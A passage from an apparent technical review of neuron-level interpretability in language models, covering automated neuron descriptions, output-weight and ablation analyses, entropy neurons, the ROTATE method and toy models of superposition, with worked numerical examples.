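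They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, places and a few other concepts, which together account for about 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. They also swapped groups of neurons at once. For most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions linked to a concept had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons, though the effect was larger for numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations on the test sentences matched the concept had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

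This result counts against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence against the descriptions themselves, which OpenAI presented as accounts of when a neuron fires, not of what effect it has. If hundreds of neurons encode the year, swapping one of them may change nothing even if its description is perfect.

### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons are gated, so each one has separate descriptions for its positive and its negative activations. The pipeline follows OpenAI's three steps with some important changes:

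1. A version of GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on descriptions that had scored well, reads 10 to 20 top excerpts with the most active tokens marked. It writes 25 candidate descriptions.
2. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicts activations from each candidate, on 20 new top excerpts and five random ones.
3. The candidate with the highest correlation becomes the neuron's description.

Generating many candidate descriptions helps because their scores can vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer, the top excerpts included "OBTAIN", "NOTABUG" and the Italian "stabilito". A description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. A third, which listed word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

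Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with ones written by a co-author, chosen for scoring better than three other annotators. The annotator saw the same excerpts, could check scores and revise, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each of 100 random neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55.

This comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because the predicting model had been trained on similar ones and may have learned to use wording that means little to people. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher for 65 of the 100 neurons. By this measure, automatic descriptions matched a careful human's by late 2024, which GPT-4's had not done in 2023.

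Much of the fourfold increase over OpenAI's average of 0.151 comes from the fine-tuned predictor rather than from better descriptions. The models and texts also differ, and four-fifths of Transluce's test excerpts are top excerpts, compared with half of OpenAI's, so an overly broad description is even less likely to lose points. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that fire on text with no connection to the Bible, and say that users need descriptions that also predict when a neuron will not fire.

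### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron fires on citations and on Korean text, a description that mentions only citations is too narrow, however well someone words it. An obvious solution is to allow more than one description. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, do this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the top excerpts and writes broad descriptions that include every plausible trigger.
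2. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #".
3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps the most central one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these up to five times, with eight candidates each time, to raise its explanation score.

They applied the method to four layers in each of three models. The ranges below cover the four layers:

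| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain may come from choosing the best of up to 40 candidates by the same score the paper reports. The study covers only the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often, so the averages may not hold for other neurons.

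The program groups GPT-4o's sentences rather than the texts that activate the neuron, so the number of descriptions is an unreliable count of the neuron's features. One neuron in Llama's layer 5 has three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of any populated places. The first two are special cases of the third. An ordinary single description of the same neuron lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. "American university towns" covers all of these and may well be a better description than any of the three, and it would make the neuron look monosemantic.

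In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by grouping the texts first. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's average activations, sort them into five clusters by meaning, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. In one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled possibly monosemantic, they found clusters for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

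To test a description, they generate new texts that fit it and compare them with ordinary texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random text of the first kind activates the neuron more than a random text of the second kind, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From clusters of the neuron's top texts | 0.85 | 0.65 |
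| From clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single descriptions of the same neurons scored 0.64, compared with 0.85 for the best of five descriptions. Keeping the best of five attempts raises the score even if the descriptions are no better, and descriptions of random sentences reach 0.68 this way. The fair comparison is between 0.85 and 0.68, which is still a clear difference and suggests that at least one of the five descriptions is usually informative.

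The other four descriptions score much lower. If the best description averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four must average (5 × 0.65 − 0.85)/4 = 0.60. The same calculation gives about 0.51 for random sentences. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best description averages 0.71 and all five average 0.52, the other four average about 0.47, no better than guessing. Most of the advantage in these tests therefore seems to come from having more chances to find one good description, rather than from finding several features that each make the neuron fire.

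A better test would score the descriptions together, as a claim that the neuron fires on A or B or C and on nothing else. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times on citations, 30 times on Korean and 30 times on scattered other tokens. "Citations" covers 40% of the firings, and "citations or Korean" covers 70%. Adding a description for each scattered token would raise coverage to 100%, but most of those descriptions would fail on new text. A set of descriptions explains a neuron only if they cover most of its firings in text that wasn't used to write them, and if the neuron usually fires on what they describe.

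## Does what a neuron responds to tell you what it does?

A description could cover every time a neuron fires and still leave out how its firing affects the model's predictions. A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the residual stream. These are separate sets of numbers, and they don't have to relate to the same thing.

The inputs that activate a neuron can be misleading about its effect, as some late neurons in GPT-2 medium show. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found that neurons that lower the logits of a set of tokens fire far more often when the next token is in that set. One such neuron lowers the logits of years, yet tends to fire just before a year such as "1970". Anyone who read only its top examples would probably conclude, wrongly, that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons fire when a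 year is plausible but not certain. The model may combine several neurons that raise and lower the logits of years to better estimate the probability of a year.

### Reading the output weights

The effect of a last-layer neuron on the logits is easy to write down. Let r be the final residual stream without the neuron's contribution, and let u_t be the row of the unembedding matrix for token t. Then

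logit of t = u_t · (r + a · w_out) / s + b_t

where s is the number by which the final normalisation step divides the vector, and b_t is a constant for each token. The neuron's own share of the logit is a · (u_t · w_out) / s. The products u_t · w_out, one for each token, are the logit weights from the first section. Since a and s are the same for every token in the vocabulary, they change the size of the effect but not which tokens gain most.

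Suppose a neuron has a logit weight of 0.9 for " an" and −0.1 for " a" (the leading space is part of the token). If a is 5 and s is 2, the neuron raises the logit of " an" by 2.25 and lowers that of " a" by 0.25. The odds of " an" against " a" rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12.

However, s depends on the whole final vector, including what the neuron added. For neurons in the earlier layers of a deeper model, the formula gives only the direct effect, as explained in the first section.

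A neuron's indirect effect can be the important one. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that seem to switch attention heads off. A head is effectively off when it puts all its attention on the first token, because what it picks up there is very small (for the median head, 19.4 times smaller than for other tokens). Neuron 3594 in layer 4 pushes a head in layer 5 towards this state, an effect that the neuron's logit weights would not show. When the researchers removed the neuron's positive activations from the head's input, the head put less attention on the first token and its output grew.

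Nobody can read 50,000 logit weights for every neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues used summary statistics to find interesting ones. The most useful is kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie very far from the average:

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here z is a token's logit weight, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 have a logit weight of 10 and the rest follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis is about 10.7. High kurtosis therefore suggests that a neuron acts on a small set of tokens. Skew measures whether the extreme values are mostly positive or mostly negative, which shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses those tokens. Other neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two. One promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses tokens that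 don't, which makes the model more likely to start a new word than continue the current one.

### Testing the effect by ablation

Ablation measures a neuron's effect directly. The researcher fixes the neuron's activation at a constant, runs the model and records how the predictions change, as Gurnee and colleagues did in 2023 with the French neuron in Pythia-70M. The measured change includes any effect that passes through later layers, which logit weights don't capture.

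The effect of ablating a neuron, or replacing its activation, depends on the replacement value. If a neuron's activation is usually around 2, setting it to zero changes the residual stream on nearly every token, and the model may do worse just because later layers receive unfamiliar input. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared several replacement values for units in attention blocks, which are not MLP neurons. When they ablated a random half of these units in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with each unit's most common value, to 48% with zero, and to between 18% and 27% with values from unrelated inputs.

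A small effect from removing a neuron is also hard to interpret. Many neurons in GPT-2 have near-duplicates, and if one can replace another, removing just one of them will change little.

### The " an" neuron

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, but a language model has to produce the article first. To predict " an", it needs information about what is likely to come next, such as "apple". In 2023, researchers traced much of this effect in GPT-2 large to a single neuron.

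They began with a prompt ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", after a similar sentence about a pear. The model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred " a". They then used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on the "apple" prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "lemon" prompt, but replace the output of one block with the saved output from the "apple" prompt.
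3. Measure how much of the original gap between the logits of " an" and " a" comes back.
4. Repeat this for every block, and then for every neuron in the most important one.

The MLP block in layer 31 (counting from 0) stood out. Patching the whole block restored 49% of the gap, and patching only its neuron 892 restored 50%.

The neuron's output weights fit this result. Their dot product with " an" is far higher than with almost any other token, and the few other outliers include " An", "An" and "an". In the top examples on Neuroscope, the neuron fires most strongly on tokens just before " an", which also fits. Someone who read only the text up to those tokens might see no pattern.

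The researchers ran about 10 million tokens through the model to look beyond the top 20 examples. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relationship was noisy at lower activations, perhaps because other neurons also promote " an". Surprisingly, " an" was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times, although it occurred 12,000 times in the text.

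This neuron's effect on the output is about as clear as such effects get. How it detects that an "an" is coming is less well understood. The patching results suggest that an attention block in layer 26 brings information about the apple to the word "picked", but they don't show how the neuron's input weights use that information. If we say the neuron fires before "an", we are describing when it fires partly in terms of its effect, which is to make "an" more likely.

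Other neurons the researchers chose in a similar way were messier. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 promotes " though", but also " however", so its activation was a much poorer guide to when the model would predict " though". The researchers then searched for pairs of a neuron and a token that matched each other and little else. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation did track the model's prediction of the token. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

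### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons favour no token. Gurnee and colleagues found the first clear example while looking at neurons with unusually large weights, which they expected to be important because training penalises large weights. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but its logit weights had the lowest variance of any neuron's. It adds almost the same amount to every logit, and adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output.

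The neuron works by changing s, the divisor in the formula above. It adds a long vector to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The stream gets longer, so s grows and all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If s doubles, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the prediction is much less confident. Such neurons are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out probabilities are.

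*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) worked out the mechanism in more detail. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the researchers found about a dozen directions in it that have almost no effect on the logits. Six neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into those directions. To test whether normalisation carries their effect, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the loss twice, once normally and once with s held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For the entropy neurons, holding s fixed removed much or most of the effect. The researchers found similar neurons in other models, including Pythia-410M and Llama 2 7B.

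One of the six, neuron 2378, seems to reduce the model's confidence in its predictions. Models become very confident when a passage repeats, because they can copy what came after it last time. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated sequences of 100 tokens, the neuron's activation changed substantially during the second copy. When they stopped it from rising above its average for the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes" in a text about skin treatments, the model was too confident that "otherapy" would follow, and the neuron reduced the loss.

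The top-activating examples would probably be a poor guide to this neuron, because repeated passages can be about anything and a short excerpt may not include the first copy. The tokens it promotes most would be no better, since its logit weights are nearly flat. But it would be wrong to conclude that the neuron has "no pattern", because it has a clear function. The account of that function is incomplete, though, since Gurnee and colleagues saw cases in which raising an entropy neuron's activation made the model more confident.

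Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, apparently because the model already predicts common tokens more often than their frequency would justify. One might instead expect such a neuron to lower confidence by promoting common tokens, which are the safe guess when nothing else is known.

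### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A neuron's input and output weights are vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare them without running the model. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses this measure to sort the neurons of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

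For an ungated neuron, there are three cases. If w_in and w_out point the same way, the neuron strengthens whatever it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point in opposite directions, the neuron weakens it (depletion). If they are at right angles, the neuron detects one thing and writes another. Gated neurons also have a gate vector, which gives six classes:

| Cosine of w_in and w_out | w_gate lies along w_out | w_gate does not |
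| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

"Along" here means a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. A conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when its gate detects that a verb should come next. A proportional change neuron writes the direction its gate detects, with a strength and sign that depend on w_in.

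In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along at least one of the directions they read, and in layers 7 to 11, 50% do. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Chance would produce far less overlap between reading and writing directions, because two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions rarely have a cosine beyond a few hundredths. The other 75% are classed as "orthogonal" because they fall short of the 0.5 cosine threshold, but many of them still write partly along a direction they read. So for a large minority of neurons, what they detect is a clue to what they write. The match is almost never perfect, and a neuron that detects "Ireland" may add something related, such as "Dublin".

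The sign of the relationship changes with depth. In all 12 models, neurons in the early-middle layers tend towards enrichment and those in the last layers towards depletion. But in GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights mostly in the first quarter of the model, and almost all the neurons that fire very often are of this kind. The pattern in gated models therefore may not hold for the small models that most single-neuron studies use.

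You also can't tell from a neuron's class how it will behave on a particular text. Judging by its weights, the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B should weaken "again" when the model is already likely to predict it. Gerstner and Schütze found that in some of these cases it strengthens the word instead. This happens because the gate value is slightly below zero, and Swish turns it into a small negative number, which reverses the neuron's effect. People often treat these small negative outputs as negligible.

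A neuron can be interpretable even when its input and output directions are unrelated. One orthogonal output neuron in OLMo-7B fires most strongly on "here or" and promotes "there", and a complete description would need to include both. But Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from the last few layers because they expected them to be clear, and most neurons may be harder to describe this way.

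### Descriptions based on the output

Automatic descriptions like OpenAI's cover only what activates a neuron. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of describing a neuron's effect on the output. The first, VocabProj, gives GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest, and asks for a description. The second, TokenChange, fixes the neuron at a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, then gives GPT-4o mini the tokens whose logits changed most. TokenChange includes the neuron's effects through later layers, but it measures them at an activation the neuron may rarely reach in normal use.

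They tested the descriptions in two ways. To test whether a description fit the neuron's inputs, another model wrote five sentences that matched it and five that didn't, and the description passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron more on average. To test whether it fit the neuron's effect on output, they had the neuron's own model write text with the neuron fixed at high values. A judge model then had to use the description to tell this text apart from two sets written with other neurons fixed.

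These are the results of the input test for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Description based on | Passed the input test |
| --- | --- |
| Top examples, best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| Top examples | 85.6% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% |

A useless description should pass about half the time, so VocabProj descriptions carry perhaps 60% as much information about when a neuron fires as ordinary ones do, even though the method uses no data on firing. On the output test the order reversed, and descriptions based on top examples did worse than the other two. The scores were low, however, and for units in MLP blocks even the best methods reached only 45% to 50%, where guessing would give 33%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP unit changes the residual stream only a little, which makes its effect hard to see in generated text.

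Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results. One unit fires on text about business and competition, and its output promotes words about war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For the rest, they complemented each other or one was a broader version of the other. These figures could well differ for neurons.

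### ROTATE

A list of promoted tokens can be as mixed as a list of top examples. If a neuron's weights combine several concepts, the list will contain some tokens from each, though the strongest concept may take up most of it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method intended to separate the concepts using only the model's weights.

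Avrahamy and colleagues use high kurtosis as a sign that a direction stands for a single concept. To support this, they compared neurons that earlier work had linked to specific concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the concept neurons were already known for their coherent lists of promoted tokens, and such lists tend to go with high kurtosis.

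ROTATE starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and looks for a nearby vector v whose vocabulary scores have higher kurtosis. It minimises

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's vocabulary scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part rewards a vector that singles out a few tokens, and the second keeps it close to the original. Without the second part, the search could end at any high-kurtosis direction, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between the two. To keep v the same length as w, the method obtains it by reflecting w:

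v = w − 2h(h · w) / |h|²

It therefore only has to learn the vector h. (A reflection isn't strictly a rotation, but here it does the same work.)

One search gives one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search would usually find the same channel, so they first mask the tokens that stand out most in v, those more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. If the first channel is about music, for example, the next search ignores the music tokens and must find a different channel. They repeat this 50 times for each weight vector.

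To test the channels, they took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and some texts that activated it, so the descriptions, unlike the channels, do depend on data. It then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the first group activated the neuron significantly more. The comparison method picked out the sparse autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights, and the table shows the better of its two versions:

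| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE scored 0.46 to 0.71, clearly better than the two autoencoder versions, which scored 0.33 to 0.49. However, the autoencoders were trained to describe the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels still failed.

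Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts that matched the removed channel and barely changed on others. The test partly guarantees this result. A text counts as matching a channel when its residual stream points most strongly along it, so removing that channel from the weights is bound to reduce the response.

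They then combined each neuron's channels into a full description for each of 150 Llama neurons, and a judge model compared these with the descriptions from Choi and colleagues. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge chose ROTATE's descriptions 63% to 69% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that top examples miss much of what happens at moderate activations. But the judge was given only texts that activated the neuron, so a description would not have been penalized for including concepts the neuron doesn't respond to.

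Researchers could also apply the method to ungated neurons, but these results come from gated models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, in layers chosen because their weights align well with the vocabulary. The method would also reveal little about an entropy neuron, whose output barely affects how the model ranks tokens.

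## Why would training put several features in one neuron?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its prediction error, and nothing in training rewards neurons that people can describe. A neuron that fires on both citations and Korean text may simply help lower that error. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons help because text contains far more useful features than a model has neurons, and most of those features are rarely present. A model can therefore represent more features by using a combination of neurons for each one instead of a single neuron. Each neuron then helps represent several features and looks polysemantic.

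The idea predates the work on neurons in language models. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, its earliest known form is a suggestion by Arora and colleagues that the embedding of a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors, one for each meaning. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) credits Olah and colleagues with developing the idea into a general hypothesis about neural networks in 2020.

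### Is there room for more features than neurons?

GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues think it probably has information about more people than that. Recognising a person's name seems to require something specific to that name, because a name is usually a particular sequence of several tokens. A model could describe people with a few general features, such as being alive or playing soccer, and 23 yes-or-no features are enough to tell 8 million people apart, but it can only apply them after it recognises the name.

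Most of these features are also very rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that language models have learned about some of the paper's own authors, who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of these authors would be inactive on almost all text.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, as in Pythia-70M, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. If features lie along such directions, a strong activation of one looks like a very weak activation of the others, which researchers call interference.

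Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far this can go. They assume that at most k of m features are present at once and that the next layer reads each feature as a weighted sum of neurons. The number of neurons needed to read every feature to within a fixed error is then at most proportional to

k² · log m

If the number of features that can be present at once, k, stays fixed, doubling the number of neurons roughly squares the number of features they can hold. Doubling k means the layer needs up to about four times as many neurons, because the number needed grows with k². Garg and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower limit on the number of neurons, so this growth is mostly unavoidable.

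However, k may not stay fixed. If every feature is present on 0.1% of tokens, for example, adding features raises the average number present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, though rarer features still allow a higher ratio of features to neurons. These results show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it.

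### Six features in four neurons

Four neurons can be paired in six ways, so they can represent six features with one pair each. The features here are invented, and 1 means that the neuron fires:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Program code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
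| Baseball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who read the top examples for neuron 1 would find French, program code and recipes, and would call it polysemantic. Yet as long as only one feature is present, the four neurons together identify it perfectly. A neuron in the next layer can detect French by computing

ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

This gives 1 for French text. It gives 0 for code, recipes, legal text and baseball, because each switches on only one of the two neurons. Poetry switches on neither, which also gives 0 after the ReLU.

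The encoding fails when features occur together. French poetry and a program that calculates baseball statistics both switch on all four neurons, so the activations don't distinguish them. A source file that begins with a software licence combines code and legal text. The activations for these two features add up to 1, 1, 2 and 0 across the four neurons, so the French detector outputs 1 although the file contains no French.

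Sharing a neuron causes fewer problems when the features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If each of six features is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then 5.9% of tokens have at least one feature and 0.15% have two or more. Overlap is therefore a problem on only about one in 40 of the tokens that have any feature. If each feature is present on 20% of tokens, that share rises to nearly half.

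The number of available pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, although using them all would create many more ways for features to interfere with each other.

### When is sharing better than dropping a feature?

An even smaller example shows why training would choose such a code. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The model has to store both in a single number, h, and then recover them. Giving them weights of +1 and −1 means that h = x₁ − x₂. The model reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h):

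| Features present | Probability | h | Values recovered | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing the neuron gives an expected error of 2p². Storing only x₁ and always outputting 0 for x₂ gives an error of 1 whenever x₂ is present, or p on average. Sharing has the lower error when 2p² < p, which is true when p is below 1/2. When p is 1%, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, which is 50 times larger.

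Without the ReLU, x₁ on its own would make the second readout −1 instead of 0, and the expected error of sharing would be 2p, which is always worse than dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues show more generally that, for two rare features in one dimension, even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout leaves almost none.

The exact threshold depends on details such as whether each readout can also add a constant. If it can, dropping x₂ adds less error, because the model can output x₂'s average instead of 0. With the weights still at +1 and −1, sharing the neuron then gives less error than dropping x₂ only when p is below about 0.38.

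The best choice also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on x₂ count I times as much as errors on x₁, the loss is (1 + I)p² for sharing, Ip for dropping x₂ and p for dropping x₁. When p is 5%, it is best to drop x₂ if I is below about 0.05, to share if I is between 0.05 and 19, and to drop x₁ if I is above 19. The best weights therefore change abruptly at these two values of I, even when I varies smoothly.

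### The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition*

In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, the researchers invented data in which they did know them. Each of n features is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list of features, x, into a shorter vector h with m dimensions and then tries to recover it:

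h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance.

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present:

- When every feature was always present, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three.
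- When each was present 20% of the time, it represented the top four as two pairs of opposite directions, as in the +1 and −1 example, and dropped the fifth.
- When each was present 10% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

In the pentagon, a feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour and −0.81 to the readouts of the other two. The ReLU alone removes the negative interference, and a negative bias can remove the small positive interference. A model without the ReLU never used superposition and always kept only the m most important features.

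The researchers looked for abrupt changes by training models to represent two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often each feature was present from 100% to 1% of the time. Depending on these settings, the trained model represented only the first feature, both features or only the second, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The boundaries matched a calculation of which of the three solutions has the lowest loss.

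Which features occur together also matters. Training tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that always occur together at right angles, where they don't interfere. The neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is weak evidence for this. A single token rarely belongs to more than one of these categories, but most pairs of topics rarely occur together anyway.

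### The same experiment with neurons

So far, h has been a vector with no special axes, more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. A ReLU neuron can't even output the −1 that the two-feature example needs. The researchers therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes its axes neurons in the usual sense. They trained 1,000 models with ten features and five neurons at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss:

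| How often each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is the code from the four-neuron example, and training found it without any instruction to do so. But this result comes from picking the best of 1,000 models, and a single training run wouldn't always find the best solution.

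One weakness of this model is that its only task is to copy its input, which makes the hidden ReLU useless. When the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where the ReLU has no effect.

The researchers therefore switched to a task that needs the ReLU: outputting the absolute value of each feature. This takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without sharing, 40 neurons could handle 20 features, but the researchers gave the model 100 features of steadily decreasing importance. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron handled a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons each handled many unimportant features, while the rest still mostly handled one each. At 0.1%, every neuron handled many features.

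Many neurons in between had one feature with a large input weight and others with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly all come from its main feature and the weaker ones from a mixture, a pattern that real neurons often show too.

Some solutions were more intricate. One neuron read two features with weights of 2 and −½ and wrote to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. As a result, the first feature interfered strongly with the second feature's output, while the second barely affected the first's. A separate neuron suppressed the second feature's output whenever this interference would have caused a large error.

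A language model's neurons have to compute new features as well as store old ones, and computing is harder. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs a wider layer to compute every task in the family than to store only the answers. The absolute-value model shows that a network can learn to compute with shared neurons, at least for a very simple function.

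The toy models support a conditional form of the hypothesis, that training will often produce polysemantic neurons if there are more useful features than neurons and the features are rare and vary in importance. But the researchers built these conditions into the data. They expect real models to have a similar mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will carry over.

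### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a budget. If wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. Each of two opposite features of equal length has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. The pentagon uses its two dimensions fully, since 5 × 2/5 = 2.

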